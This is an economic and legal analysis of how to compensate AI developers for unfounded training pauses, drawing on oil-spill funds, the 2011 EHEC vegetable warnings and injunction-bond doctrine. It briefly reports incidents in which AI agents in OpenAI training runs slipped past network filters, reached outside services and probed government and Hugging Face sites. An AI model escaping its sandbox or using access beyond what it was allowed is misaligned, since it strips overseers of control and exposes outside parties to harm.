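Payments followed a similar order. Successful claimants in categories A, B and C first received up to $2,500 each. The commission then paid up to $100,000 on each remaining award in any category, in rounds of $25,000 and $75,000. From October 2000, claimants in categories D, E and F received up to $5 million, then further rounds of up to $10 million. This order put individuals first, although companies, governments and international organisations were owed 77.7% of the money.

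A fund for training pauses could use fixed payments if the law let small suppliers claim, since assessing each loss might cost more than the loss itself. A developer with a large claim might fare worse, judging by the commission's record. The Security Council cut Iraq's contribution from 30% of oil revenue to 25% in 2000 and 5% in 2003, and payments stopped for about three years while Iraq fought Islamic State. The last award was not fully paid until January 2022. The commission decided not to pay interest, largely because it lacked the money. A $600 million award paid to a developer ten years late and without interest would be worth about $368 million at a discount rate of 5%.

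### The cucumber warning of 2011

In May 2011, during an *E. coli* outbreak in northern Germany, Hamburg's health minister announced that a laboratory had found the bacteria on Spanish cucumbers. The cucumbers carried a different strain from the one making people ill. Investigators later traced the outbreak, which killed 53 people in Germany, to sprouts grown from Egyptian fenugreek seeds. By then demand for salad vegetables had collapsed and Russia had banned imports of fresh produce from the EU, according to Food Safety News' *German Court* (2015).

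The European Commission offered growers €150 million, which farm ministers rejected as too low. DW's *Crop compensation* (2011) reports that the Commission then raised the offer to €210 million. According to Just Food, this increased the payment from 30% to 50% of the average 2007–2010 selling price. Growers who belonged to producer organisations could bring the total to 70% with other subsidies.

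The rules followed on 17 June, just over three weeks after the first press reports. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 585/2011* (2011) covered cucumbers, tomatoes, lettuces and endives, peppers and courgettes that growers withdrew from sale, harvested early or left in the fields between 26 May and 30 June. It set standard maximum rates, such as an additional €24 per 100 kg of cucumbers withdrawn. Growers had to apply by 11 July and declare that they had no insurance payout or other public money for the same produce. If requests exceeded the budget, the Commission would reduce them all by the same percentage.

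Requests exceeded the original budget, but the EU raised it to €227 million instead of cutting payments. Agence Europe's *E.coli* (2011) reported that 22 member states had applied. Spain had the largest allocation, about €71 million, followed by Poland with €46 million (FoodIngredientsFirst's *EU Member States Agree to Increased Support for Vegetables Sector* (2011)). National authorities had to pay the growers by 15 October.

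The growers still bore most of the loss. Food Safety News' *EU Tallies Human & Economic Damages From O104 Outbreak* (2012) reports later Commission figures of €812.6 million in losses, of which states declared €226.2 million and the EU reimbursed €178.2 million, or about 22% of the total. According to barfblog's *Bureaucracy in (non) action*, the loss figure was a minimum for the first two weeks, whereas the payments covered five, so the true share must have been lower. The scheme paid nothing for vegetables that growers sold at a very low price. A pause fund that promised 80% could likewise cover a smaller share of developers' actual losses if it defined the covered loss narrowly.

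### The claims against German authorities

Frunet, a Spanish vegetable company that Hamburg had named, sued the city in November 2011. In 2015 a Hamburg court ruled that the city had to pay compensation and left the amount for later. The city appealed, then settled. The Seaside Gazette's *Hamburg pays out over pepinos* (2017) put the settlement at €400,000 to €700,000 for each of two Spanish companies. Reports differ on whether the original claim of about €2.28 million covered Frunet alone or both companies, so they recovered between 18% and 61% of the claim, six years after the warning.

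HortiDaily's *Germany to pay compensation for 2011 EHEC crisis* explains why the two companies Hamburg named did not recover all their losses. Hamburg had to pay only for the extra harm it caused by naming them, not for the slump that affected every grower. Frunet's trader admitted that the two kinds of loss were difficult to separate.

Growers who sued over a more general warning received no damages. The warning came from two federal institutes, the Robert Koch Institute and the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), which advised people not to eat raw tomatoes, cucumbers and leaf lettuce, especially in northern Germany. According to BfR, a Berlin court dismissed two claims because the outbreak was severe and the institutes had explained how uncertain their evidence was. The growers withdrew their appeals in 2015 after the higher court indicated that it agreed.

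These cases suggest that an AI regulator should be careful about what it announces. If it estimates a 10% chance that a developer's model is dangerous but issues a notice saying the model "is dangerous", it could drive away customers and add to the developer's losses from the pause. A notice that gave the 10% estimate and explained its basis would probably do less damage and be easier to defend.

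The public scheme also helped far more growers than the lawsuits did. Within months, it paid out at least 127 times as much as Hamburg's two settlements, and no grower had to prove that an official had made a mistake. It also covered peppers and courgettes, which the federal warning had not mentioned. But the EU designed the scheme after the losses had begun, under pressure from ministers who represented thousands of farmers. A single AI developer, particularly a foreign one, could not count on similar political support, so a pause law should set the compensation terms in advance.

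### What a pause fund would cost

Suppose eight developers contribute equally to a fund that covers 80% of the loss from every unfounded pause. The paused developer bears the other 20%, so it still has a reason to avoid causing false alarms. If two pauses that each cost $600 million prove unfounded in a year, the fund pays $480 million for each, or $960 million in total, and each developer contributes $120 million. The oil funds' levies due in March 2026 came to £34.5 million worldwide. The eight developers alone would have to contribute about 20 times that amount.

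The fund would also need a limit on its annual payouts, because otherwise its members could not know how much they might owe. With a limit of $1.2 billion, no developer would contribute more than $150 million a year. A third unfounded pause in the same year would raise the covered losses to $1.44 billion, so each paused developer would receive $400 million instead of $480 million and bear a third of its loss instead of a fifth.

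If unfounded pauses occur independently at an average rate of two a year, the Poisson distribution, a standard way to model such counts, gives a 32% chance of three or more in any year, which would cause a shortfall. Raising the limit to $1.92 billion, enough for four pauses, would reduce that chance to about 5% but increase each developer's maximum contribution to $240 million.

The pauses may not be independent, though. If evidence from one model led a regulator to stop a whole class of runs, five of the eight developers might be paused at once. Their covered losses would be $2.4 billion, twice the original limit, and each would get back only 40% of its total loss. The fund would therefore cover the smallest share of losses for developers paused because of someone else's model, who arguably have the best claim to compensation. A separate limit for class-wide pauses, backed by public money,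 would be fairer.

The fund would face the same timing problem as the oil funds, because its administrators could not know in March whether more pauses would follow in October. It could start by paying $300 million for each unfounded pause, which is all it could afford if there were four. If the year ended with only two, it would pay each developer another $180 million.

### How to divide the contributions

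Equal contributions make sense only if the developers are of similar size. The closest equivalent to a tonne of oil is a unit of computing. If members reported 9.6 × 10^27 operations of training in a year, a levy of $10 million per 10^26 operations would raise the $960 million. A developer that did 40% of the training would pay $384 million, but its runs would probably also be the most expensive to pause. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations could exempt small companies, much as the 150,000-tonne threshold exempts small oil importers.

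Regulators would already have to count operations to know which runs the law covers. But computing is harder to observe than a tanker in port, and developers would have a reason to under-report it. They could also reduce their share by training equally capable models with fewer operations. If the fund set its rate each year by dividing the money it needed by the total operations, as the oil funds do with tonnes, it would still raise enough, but less efficient developers would pay more of the total.

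Revenue is easier to audit than computing and a better guide to what a company can afford. But a start-up that had trained enormous models and not yet sold anything would contribute almost nothing, and a company such as Google would have to separate its AI revenue from its advertising revenue. Computing seems the better basis for contributions, if inspectors can check the companies' reports. The fund should use figures from the year before the pause, so developers can't reduce their contributions once they know that a large claim is coming.

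Under a treaty, states could contribute instead, but they would argue over their shares. Japan accounted for 31.64% of the oil when the Supplementary Fund collected its first contributions, for 2006. The rules capped Japan's share at 20%, and companies in other states paid the difference until the cap ended in 2010. If developers in one country did 70% of the world's frontier training and a treaty capped that country's share at 40%, the other members would have to pay another $288 million a year, mostly to compensate their own developers' strongest competitors. A country with such a large share of the industry should not get a cap.

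### Whether developers would only insure one another

The oil funds take money from companies that use a risky form of transport and give it to fishermen, hoteliers and others who suffer from spills. In a pause fund financed by developers, the contributors and the claimants would be the same companies. If two of the eight developers were paused in a year and lost $600 million each, each of the two would receive $480 million from the fund and contribute $120 million, for a net loss of $240 million. The other six would each lose the $120 million they contributed. Together the eight would lose $1.2 billion, the same as without a fund.

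If every developer was paused equally often, each would need the fund once in four years. Over that time it would contribute $480 million and receive the same amount. The fund would still help a company that could not survive losing $600 million at once, but a company with large cash reserves would gain very little. Such a company would also have a good reason to oppose the fund if its own runs were rarely paused, because it would be subsidising competitors whose models caused more alarms.

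A fund of this kind therefore protects developers from ruin, but the public pays nothing for its own protection unless governments contribute too. If governments provided half of the $960 million, each developer's contribution would fall to $60 million, and the industry would bear $720 million of the yearly loss instead of $1.2 billion. The EU compensated vegetable growers entirely from public money, but AI developers are more responsible for the danger than the growers were, so it seems more reasonable for them to share the cost.

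### Reserves and decisions

The oil funds can collect most of their money after a spill because the cost is spread over importers in many countries. A pause fund with eight members would be more vulnerable to a member's default. If one went bankrupt, the other seven would each have to contribute about $137 million instead of $120 million. The fund should therefore start with enough money for at least one pause, or $60 million from each member, and require bank guarantees for the rest. Like the oil funds, it could return whatever it did not need.

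Contributors should not decide claims. Seven competitors would pay $420 million of a $480 million award, so they would have a strong reason to reject it, and they would learn a lot about the claimant's business from its accounts. The UN Compensation Commission had panels of outside experts in law, accounting, engineering and other fields assess claims. A council of government representatives approved the awards and never sent a claim back for further review. A pause fund could use the same structure, with confidential evidence and a right to challenge awards in court. The fund, like the pausing body, should have no role in the confirmation review.

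The fund should also be able to recover its money from a dishonest requester. Otherwise, a rival could obtain a pause with false evidence and leave the other developers to pay for most of it. Suppose the fund pays $480 million before the fraud is discovered, and the rival is then ordered to pay the full $600 million. The fund would take back its $480 million, and the paused developer would receive the remaining $120 million.

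## Calculating the loss from a paused training run

Whoever pays for an unfounded pause needs a figure for the developer's loss. The formula has four parts:

**loss = idle computing cost − value of redeployed capacity + restart and staff costs + profit lost through delay**

In the running example, the order stops 200,000 accelerators, the specialised chips used to train AI models. Each costs an assumed $3 an hour. The developer moves half of them to other work worth 80% of what they cost, and loses $4 million of profit a day because the model is released late.

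| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Idle computing | 200,000 chips × 1,080 hours × $3 | $648 million |
| Redeployed capacity | Half of $648 million × 80% | −$259.2 million |
| Restart and staff | $8.7 million + $22.5 million | $31.2 million |
| Delayed profit | 45 days × $4 million | $180 million |
| **Total** | | **$600 million** |

### What the developer has to prove

To calculate its loss from idle computing, the developer needs its rental contracts, invoices, and logs showing which chips the run was using when the pause order arrived.

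A developer that owns its chips pays no rent, so the parties would have to agree on another measure. At the price Scher and colleagues used, about $500,000 for 16 chips, the cluster would cost $6.25 billion. If that cost is spread over an assumed life of four years, the share for 45 days is about $193 million, less than a third of the rental figure. The rental price is the better measure if the developer has to rent other chips to catch up, or could have rented its own to someone else. The payer should then deduct the cost of the electricity that the idle chips don't use. A saving of 10 cents per chip per hour would reduce the claim by $21.6 million if none of the chips were redeployed.

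The value of redeployed capacity should include work the developer could reasonably have moved to the chips but didn't. Otherwise the developer could leave the chips idle at the payer's expense. But moving work takes time. If the developer needed five days to redeploy half the cluster, it would recover $28.8 million less than in the table.

After the pause ends, engineers have to reload the checkpoint, test the hardware and repeat any training done after the checkpoint was saved. The restart cost in the example is $8.7 million, which pays for 14.5 hours of the whole cluster's time. The other $22.5 million pays 500 employees for 45 days at an assumed $1,000 a day each. The developer can claim this pay only for people who had nothing else useful to do.

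Delayed profit is the hardest item to prove because it depends on what would have happened without the order. The developer needs its dated release plans, evidence of demand, and an estimate of what serving the extra customers would have cost.

### Idle chips, lost profit and double counting

A claim can count the same money twice if the developer confuses revenue with profit. Suppose the late release loses it $500 million in sales, but serving those customers would have cost $320 million, mostly for chips. Its lost profit is $180 million. If it claimed the whole $500 million, the total claim would come to $920 million, and the payer would be covering $320 million in expenses the developer never had.

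A developer that rents the cluster for an extra 45 days to finish the paused run pays for the time the chips sat idle and also releases the model late. Those are separate losses, so it can claim both. But if its lease ends on a fixed date and it cancels its next run to finish this one, it pays no extra rent, and its loss is the cancelled run. It could value that loss at the rent for the wasted hours or at the profit the cancelled run would have made, but it should not receive both.

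The payer can double count too. If the redeployed chips served paying customers, the company's overall profit may not have fallen during the pause. A payer that deducted the value of that use, and then cited the steady profit as proof that the delay cost nothing, would count the same gain twice.

### How the example compares with spending in 2026

The example's cluster costs $14.4 million a day, much less than a leading developer now spends on computing. Sacra, an investor research company, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $9.863 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107 million a day. The cluster's cost is about 13% of that. Anthropic's figure includes the chips that serve its customers, which would normally keep running during a training pause.

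A single contract can also be larger than the one in the example. Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month for computing at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, according to the blog anintent, which cites CNBC and SpaceX's prospectus. That is about $1.85 billion over 45 days, enough to rent about 571,000 chips at $3 an hour each. If it paid for only 200,000 chips, the price would be about $8.56 an hour each, and the $600 million loss would rise to about $1.3 billion with the other assumptions unchanged. The $3 price is therefore an important assumption, because each extra dollar an hour adds $129.6 million to the loss, even after redeployment.

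Developers can't easily escape these bills during a pause. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $895.4 billion of computing commitments. But the company also bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at a higher cost than its usual supply, which suggests that spare chips were valuable. A developer in that position could use its paused chips instead of buying more capacity. If half the example's cluster replaced chips that would have cost $4 an hour, redeployment would be worth $432 million and the total loss would fall to $427.2 million. An assumption of 80% may therefore be too low when computing is scarce.

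The $180 million of delayed profit looks modest for a company of Anthropic's size. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or about $8.3 billion in 45 days, and it spent roughly 58 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue. If the other 42 cents were profit, a loss of $180 million would come from about $430 million of delayed sales, or 5% of the 45-day revenue. The 42 cents is rough because the computing spending includes research and the calculation leaves out other costs.

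The choice of profit measure could decide the claim. A court should take the extra revenue the model would have brought in and subtract the extra cost of earning it, leaving out salaries and research that the company would have paid for anyway. A payer might point out that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, and argue that a company making a loss has no profit to lose. But Sacra gives an adjusted operating margin of 15% for the third quarter, which excludes stock-based pay and about $2 billion of charges for matching donations. On $430 million of delayed sales, the adjusted margin gives a lost profit of $64.5 million, while the 42-cent estimate gives $180 million.

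Forecasts also need checking. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's growth had slowed, so a claim that assumed its earlier growth would continue would have overstated its loss.

The table shows how the example's total changes with redeployment and delayed profit. Redeployed chips keep 80% of their value throughout.

| Chips redeployed | No delayed profit | $180 million | $1 billion |
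|---|---|---|---|
| None | $679.2 million | $859.2 million | $1,679.2 million |
| Half | $420 million | $600 million | $1,420 million |
| All | $160.8 million | $340.8 million | $1,160.8 million |

The largest figure is more than ten times the smallest, although the order, the cluster and the 45 days are the same in every case.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI's recent pause shows what a developer may stop in practice. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot service, though it was supposed to work from an offline copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company first stopped that run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of those models with tools. Training resumed on 1 October,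 after 11 days (Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives the date).

Not all training stopped for the full 11 days. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the wider halt to Friday 25 September, five days after the incident. If a cluster like the one in the example had stopped on the 25th, six idle days would have cost $86.4 million before accounting for any redeployment. Counting from the 20th would have given $158.4 million. A claim should therefore list each run's start and end dates.

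The September pause applied only to OpenAI's most capable models, so work on weaker ones could continue. Smaller training runs and customer products had also continued during an earlier two-week pause, announced in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI also had a good use for spare chips in September. Nine days before the incident, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of computing power. But the September pause also covered evaluation and tool use, which left fewer jobs for the idle chips than a pause on training alone would have.

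OpenAI does not seem to have published a cost for either pause. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company described the pause in training and evaluation as having a competitive cost. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" when describing the company's earlier security work. Forlini cites experts who estimate that OpenAI used $4 million to $15 million of computing to investigate its models' hacking of Hugging Face, but that figure is almost no help in estimating what the pause cost.

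The August episode also shows that a loss can outlast the pause. When OpenAI announced that the two weeks were over, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was still on hold, and many other jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems. A developer should be able to claim for such a delay if the order caused it, but not for improvements it chose to make while its chips were idle.

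OpenAI made both decisions itself, so nobody owes it compensation. Even if a regulator had ordered the September pause, it would be a weak basis for a claim, because the gap in the network filters was real.

### A pause on one developer and a pause on all

A developer that stops alone loses more than one that stops with its rivals, because customers who want a better model can buy one from a company that kept working. In August, while OpenAI slowed down, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards were good enough to continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Sam Altman discussed a coordinated pause with OpenAI's staff in September, and the company later argued that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind.

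A developer loses less when its rivals also pause, because its profit is delayed rather than lost. Suppose the paused model would have earned $4 million a day for a year, until rivals' newer models replaced it. If only this developer pauses, the rivals still release theirs on time, so its model has 45 fewer days on the market and it loses $180 million. If everyone pauses for 45 days, the model can still have its full year. The developer receives the same $1.46 billion 45 days late, which costs it about $18 million at an interest rate of 10%. The total loss falls from $600 million to $438 million.

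A disadvantage of pausing every developer is that they would all have spare chips at the same time. If that reduced the value of redeployed capacity from 80% to 60%, each developer in the example's position would lose another $64.8 million, for a total of about $503 million, which is still well below $600 million. Developers that use the spare chips to serve their own customers would avoid much of the fall in value.

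Assessors should therefore not automatically apply the $180 million figure from one type of pause to the other. If a regulator stops a whole class of runs, the assessors should check which rivals also stopped, because a rival abroad, or one training a slightly smaller model, might have continued.

### Lost leads, share prices and other people's losses

A developer may claim that a pause made it lose its lead over rivals as well as 45 days of profit. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, estimates that leads on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, have a half-life of six to 12 months. At that rate, a lead would shrink by roughly 8% to 16% in 45 days. If the developer could show that its lead was worth $2 billion in future profit, the delay would cost it about $160 million to $310 million.

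However, a lead is worth money because it brings in customers, and a forecast of delayed profit may already include those customers. The developer should therefore have to include its lost lead in that forecast instead of claiming it separately. PitchBook also notes that switching costs, unlike benchmark leads, do not fade in this way. They help a paused developer keep its existing customers but make it harder to win back customers who signed with a rival during the pause. A list of contracts lost during those 45 days would be much better evidence than a benchmark ranking.

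A fall in the share price is an even less reliable measure. If a company worth $300 billion lost 2% of its value on the day of the order, the fall would be $6 billion, ten times the loss in the example. Part of that might reflect fear of future regulation or news about the whole industry. The rest would mostly be investors' estimate of the profit the company was already claiming.

An order's effect on a company's value is hard to predict, as a recent case in the United States shows. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled them for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its shares for a stock market listing before 21 May 2027 from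 about 88% to 78%. But its median forecast of the company's market value after listing rose to $1.09 trillion. A claim for compensation would therefore show harm if it used the first forecast but not if it used the second. Anthropic's shares had never traded publicly (Anthropic, 2026, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*), so there was no market price to settle the matter.

Investors should not receive separate compensation, because paying the developer already benefits them. Someone who sold shares cheaply during the pause may be permanently worse off, but the buyer made a matching gain.

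Customers' losses depend on what the order stopped. The June order took away products people were already using, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries. Access to Fable 5 returned about two weeks later, according to Fortune (2026). A pause in training leaves current models on sale, so customers only wait longer for the next one. Few could prove what an unfinished model would have been worth to them. If the developer is compensated for a refund or damages it owed a customer for late delivery, it must leave that sale out of its lost profit.

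It can be unclear how much of a loss an order caused. The June order, for example, restricted foreigners, wherever they were, but American customers lost access too. Similarly, a developer ordered to stop one run might stop four others as a precaution. It should be compensated for stopping the others only if it could not obey the order without doing so, for instance because all five runs shared the same systems.

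### When the pause benefits the developer

Sometimes a review finds no danger but does find a flaw that would have cost the developer money. Suppose the reviewers discover corrupted data that would have forced the developer to repeat ten days of training. At $14.4 million a day, finding it saves the developer $144 million and reduces its net loss to $456 million.

The payer should be able to deduct that saving, because the developer would have borne the cost without the pause. But the payer should have to prove that the flaw would otherwise have gone unnoticed. If the developer's engineers would have found it two days later, the pause saved only two days of wasted training, or $28.8 million. Vaguer benefits, such as greater public trust in a model that has passed a review, should not count, because they are as hard to value as a fall in the share price.

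If a regulator required new safeguards before training could resume, and the review then found no danger, their cost would be part of the developer's loss for as long as the requirement lasted. This cost can include extra computing. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the model activity it monitors. A developer that adopted similar monitoring because it thought its models needed it could not claim the cost.

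### Full compensation, out-of-pocket costs and fixed rates

Full compensation would pay the developer in the example $600 million. It comes closest to undoing the harm, but it requires a forecast of profits from a model that does not exist yet. The developer would have to disclose its release plans, prices and expected costs to people who might later work for its competitors. A long dispute over the forecast would also delay payment of the undisputed items.

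A rule that covers out-of-pocket costs but not delayed profit would pay $420 million in the example. The developer could prove most of that amount with invoices and computer logs, but it would bear 30% of its loss, or about 70% if its delayed profit were $1 billion. The rule would therefore cover the smallest share of the loss when a delay did the most commercial damage, which is also when a rival would have had the strongest reason to cause the delay.

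Compensation could treat owners and renters of chips very differently. If an owner could claim only the falling value of its hardware, and redeployed half of it on the same terms, it would receive about $147 million, including restart and staff costs. A renter with the same cluster would receive $420 million. The law should use one standard price per chip-hour for both, with separate prices for different kinds of chip.

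A fixed daily rate avoids most of the argument. Shipping contracts have long used one called demurrage, a daily sum agreed in advance for keeping a ship in port too long. For training pauses, the law could set a rate per chip so that the payment rises with the size of the cluster. At $50 per chip per day, the developer in the example would receive $10 million a day, or $450 million in total. Insurers and funds could calculate what a pause of any length would cost them, and the developer could receive weekly payments while the review continued.

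The rate would also give the developer a good reason to redeploy its chips, because the developer would keep whatever they earned. But the developer could end up better off than before the pause. If it redeployed the whole cluster and had no delayed profit, it would lose $160.8 million and still receive $450 million. If it redeployed nothing and had $1 billion of delayed profit, it would receive the same sum for a loss of almost $1.7 billion.

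A rate that falls after the first few days would match the developer's costs more closely. The developer could receive the full rental price of $72 per chip per day for five days, and $43.20 after that, when it has had time to move half the cluster to other work. Over 45 days the payments would total $417.6 million, which equals the net cost of idle computing in the example if redeployment takes five days. The regulator would have to update the rates at least once a year, since the price of computing can change quickly.

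The best arrangement is probably to pay a fixed rate for idle computing and to reimburse restart and staff costs from invoices. Assessors could then pay most of an ordinary claim quickly. Developers should have to prove delayed profit separately, and the case for paying it is strongest when the requester obtained the pause dishonestly. A rival that used false evidence to delay a competitor, for example, should have to pay for the delay as well as the idle chips. A fund or treasury that covers honest mistakes could reasonably leave delayed profit with the developer, as part of its retained share.

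## Deterring frivolous requests without discouraging legitimate alarms

A rival that lies to obtain a pause should pay for the developer's whole loss, but charging honest requesters that much would deter most of them. A much smaller payment can discourage careless requests. The right amount depends mainly on how much of the pause's benefit goes to the requester.

### How much a requester should pay

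Let p be the chance that the run is dangerous, H the harm that a pause would avoid, and L the developer's loss. On average, society gains from a pause when

**pH > (1 − p)L**

The left side is the expected harm avoided, and the right side is the expected cost of stopping a harmless run. With H at $60 billion and L at $600 million, the sides are equal when p is L/(H + L), or about 1%. This comparison excludes the developer's loss if the run is dangerous, because a dangerous run would have to stop anyway, and including that loss would barely change the threshold.

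The requester makes a different comparison. Let b be its own benefit if the danger is real, and s the amount it must pay if it is not. It asks for a pause when

**pb > (1 − p)s**

so its threshold is s/(b + s). Suppose the safety organisation in the running example would receive $600 million of the $60 billion benefit. If it had to pay the developer's full loss, it would wait until the chance of danger reached 50%. At a 10% chance, it would expect to gain $60 million and pay $540 million, so it would stay silent. Society would lose a pause that avoids $6 billion of expected harm at an expected cost of $540 million.

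The two thresholds match when

**s = Lb/H**

which is $6 million here. A requester that receives 1% of the benefit should bear 1% of the developer's loss.

A rival also benefits from any pause because its competitor falls behind. Suppose that advantage is worth $50 million, and the rival would receive the same $600 million benefit if the danger were real. If s were $6 million, the rival could request a pause of a run it knew to be harmless and make $44 million. Restoring the 1% threshold would require a payment of about $56.5 million, which is the original $6 million plus the $50 million gain, raised slightly because the rival pays in only 99% of cases. If the rival gained $1 billion from any pause, s would have to be about $1.016 billion, which is more than the developer lost.

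These amounts are meant to deter frivolous requests. In most cases, a compensation fund, the treasury or the developer itself would still bear most of the developer's loss.

### What the model assumes

Nobody can measure b or H precisely, and the result is very sensitive to both. The table keeps the developer's loss at $600 million.

| Harm avoided (H) | Society's threshold | Payment if b is $600 million | Payment if b is $10 million |
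|---|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | 9.1% | $60 million | $1 million |
| $60 billion | 1.0% | $6 million | $100,000 |
| $600 billion | 0.1% | $600,000 | $10,000 |

The payment falls as the harm (H) grows, so a requester who had to estimate H would have a reason to exaggerate it. A pause law should therefore set standard amounts for broad categories of requester instead of asking a judge to work out H in each case.

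The $10 million column is probably closer to a charity's real position. Its staff and members would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe, but so would everyone else. If several charities had the same evidence, each might also wait for another to take the financial risk. Letting them make a joint request and split the payment would reduce that problem.

The model also assumes that requesters care only about average results. At a 1% chance of danger, a requester would pay 99 times out of 100. A large company could treat those payments as a cost of doing business, but an organisation with $7 million of annual revenue could not survive many $6 million payments before one of its requests proved justified.

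Another assumption is that the length of the pause is fixed. Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, argues that judges should consider what they might learn while an injunction is in force, as well as the harm that acting or not acting could cause. If the reviewers could dismiss a false alarm by day 10, the loss would be about $133 million, and the pause would be worth ordering if the chance of danger were 0.2%.

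Finally, in the model, every request produces a pause. In practice, a court or regulator would examine the evidence and refuse weak requests, but it cannot consider a request that nobody makes. Setting the payment somewhat too low is therefore safer than setting it too high.

### Posner's formula and the case for full liability

The condition for society closely resembles a formula for injunctions from Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*. Hospital Products made surgical staplers and had cut off its American distributor, which sued to keep the contract going. Posner reasoned that a judge who has to decide early should choose the mistake likely to cost less, and grant the injunction only if

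**P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd**

P is the applicant's chance of winning at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the applicant if the judge wrongly refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. Posner offered the formula as a summary of the tests judges already used, not as a new legal standard, and accepted that judges usually cannot put numbers on these harms.

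He also allowed judges to add harm to third parties to either side. A safety organisation would need a 50% chance of being right if the judge counted only its own $600 million of harm against the developer's $600 million, but 1% would be enough if the judge included the public's harm.

The formula is less helpful when someone has promised to compensate the defendant. The distributor had posted a $5 million bond, and Posner took this into account when he assessed the harm to Hospital Products. Under the same approach, a bond that covered a developer's whole loss would bring Hd close to zero, and the formula would support a pause for almost any chance of danger, however small. But the chips would still sit idle, so a regulator deciding whether a pause is worthwhile should count the full $600 million even if the developer will get it back.

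Brooks and Schwartz (2005), in *Legal Uncertainty, Economic Efficiency, and the Preliminary Injunction Doctrine*, saw the duty to pay as a way to get the right decision about whether a disputed activity should go ahead. Someone whose right to act is uncertain gets all the benefits of acting, but discounts the harm to others by the chance of never having to pay for it. An injunction transfers the decision to the plaintiff. A plaintiff who must reimburse the defendant's costs of complying whenever the defendant wins will consider those costs before requesting an injunction.

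Brooks (2016), in *Interlocutory Remedies*, develops the argument with the example of a seller who can deliver goods at a cost of 70 to a buyer who values them at 100. There is a 50% chance that the seller has no legal duty to deliver. Delivery would create a net gain of 30, but the seller would refuse because the expected damages are only 50, less than the cost of delivering. With an injunction, the buyer gets goods worth 100 and faces a 50% chance of reimbursing the seller's 70. That leaves the buyer with 65 on average, compared with 50 from suing for damages, so the buyer asks for the injunction. If delivery cost 120, the injunction would leave the buyer with only 40 on average, and the buyer would not ask for it. Full liability therefore makes the buyer ask only when the goods are worth more than they cost to deliver.

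The buyer in this example receives the entire benefit of the order, so b equals H in the requester model and the formula for s gives the full $600 million. The argument for full liability does not apply to a safety organisation that would pay the full cost but receives 1% of the benefit.

*Preliminary Injunctions* (Leubsdorf, 2007) objected that Brooks and Schwartz's proposal would let anyone with some legal claim obtain an injunction by posting a large enough bond. Leubsdorf, whose earlier work set out the reasoning behind Posner's formula, thought judges should still consider the strength of the claim and the irreparable harm to each side. The objection is especially strong for training pauses, because a rich rival could otherwise obtain one by posting a large bond.

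### Nominal bonds in American courts

American judges often reduce or waive bonds for plaintiffs who sue over pollution or civil rights. *Preliminary Injunctions and Environmental Litigation* (2026), a note in *Ecology Law Quarterly*, describes a case from St. Croix in the Virgin Islands. In 2021 an oil refinery restarted after a long closure and within a week sprayed oil mist over nearby homes, contaminating residents' water tanks. The refinery agreed to supply bottled water until September 2022. When it stopped, residents asked for an injunction to make it continue, and a judge granted one for those who could not buy water without giving up other necessities.

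The judge set the bond at $50,000, which he accepted was minimal compared with the cost of the water. A federal appeals court upheld the amount in 2024, holding that a bond should ideally cover the defendant's whole loss, but that a judge may set a lower one after finding that the plaintiffs cannot post the full amount and weighing the hardship to each side. The court also wanted the bond to make plaintiffs "think carefully" before accepting an injunction, and $50,000 was enough to do that for residents who could not afford water.

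In cases against the government, bonds are often lower still. Robinson (2026), in *Preserving Preliminary Relief*, cites cases from early 2025 in which judges required no security from refugees, medical patients and people defending birthright citizenship. In a challenge to orders against diversity programmes, a Maryland judge set what the ruling called a nominal bond of zero dollars, because a substantial one would probably have kept the plaintiffs out of court.

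Robinson supports these results but finds much of the reasoning weak. In the patients' case, the judge refused a bond because the plaintiffs would probably win, so the government was unlikely to suffer a wrongful loss. Robinson points out that this reasoning would abolish bonds in nearly every case, since applicants usually have to show that they will probably win. The same reasoning would not help a safety organisation that saw a 10% chance of danger, because the developer would probably turn out to be right. The organisation would have to rely on the size of the possible harm and its own inability to pay.

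In March 2025 the White House told federal agencies to demand full security from anyone seeking an injunction against the government, except in extraordinary circumstances. In its memorandum, it accused activist organisations of using meritless lawsuits for "fundraising and political grandstanding", but gave no figures for how many such lawsuits had failed.

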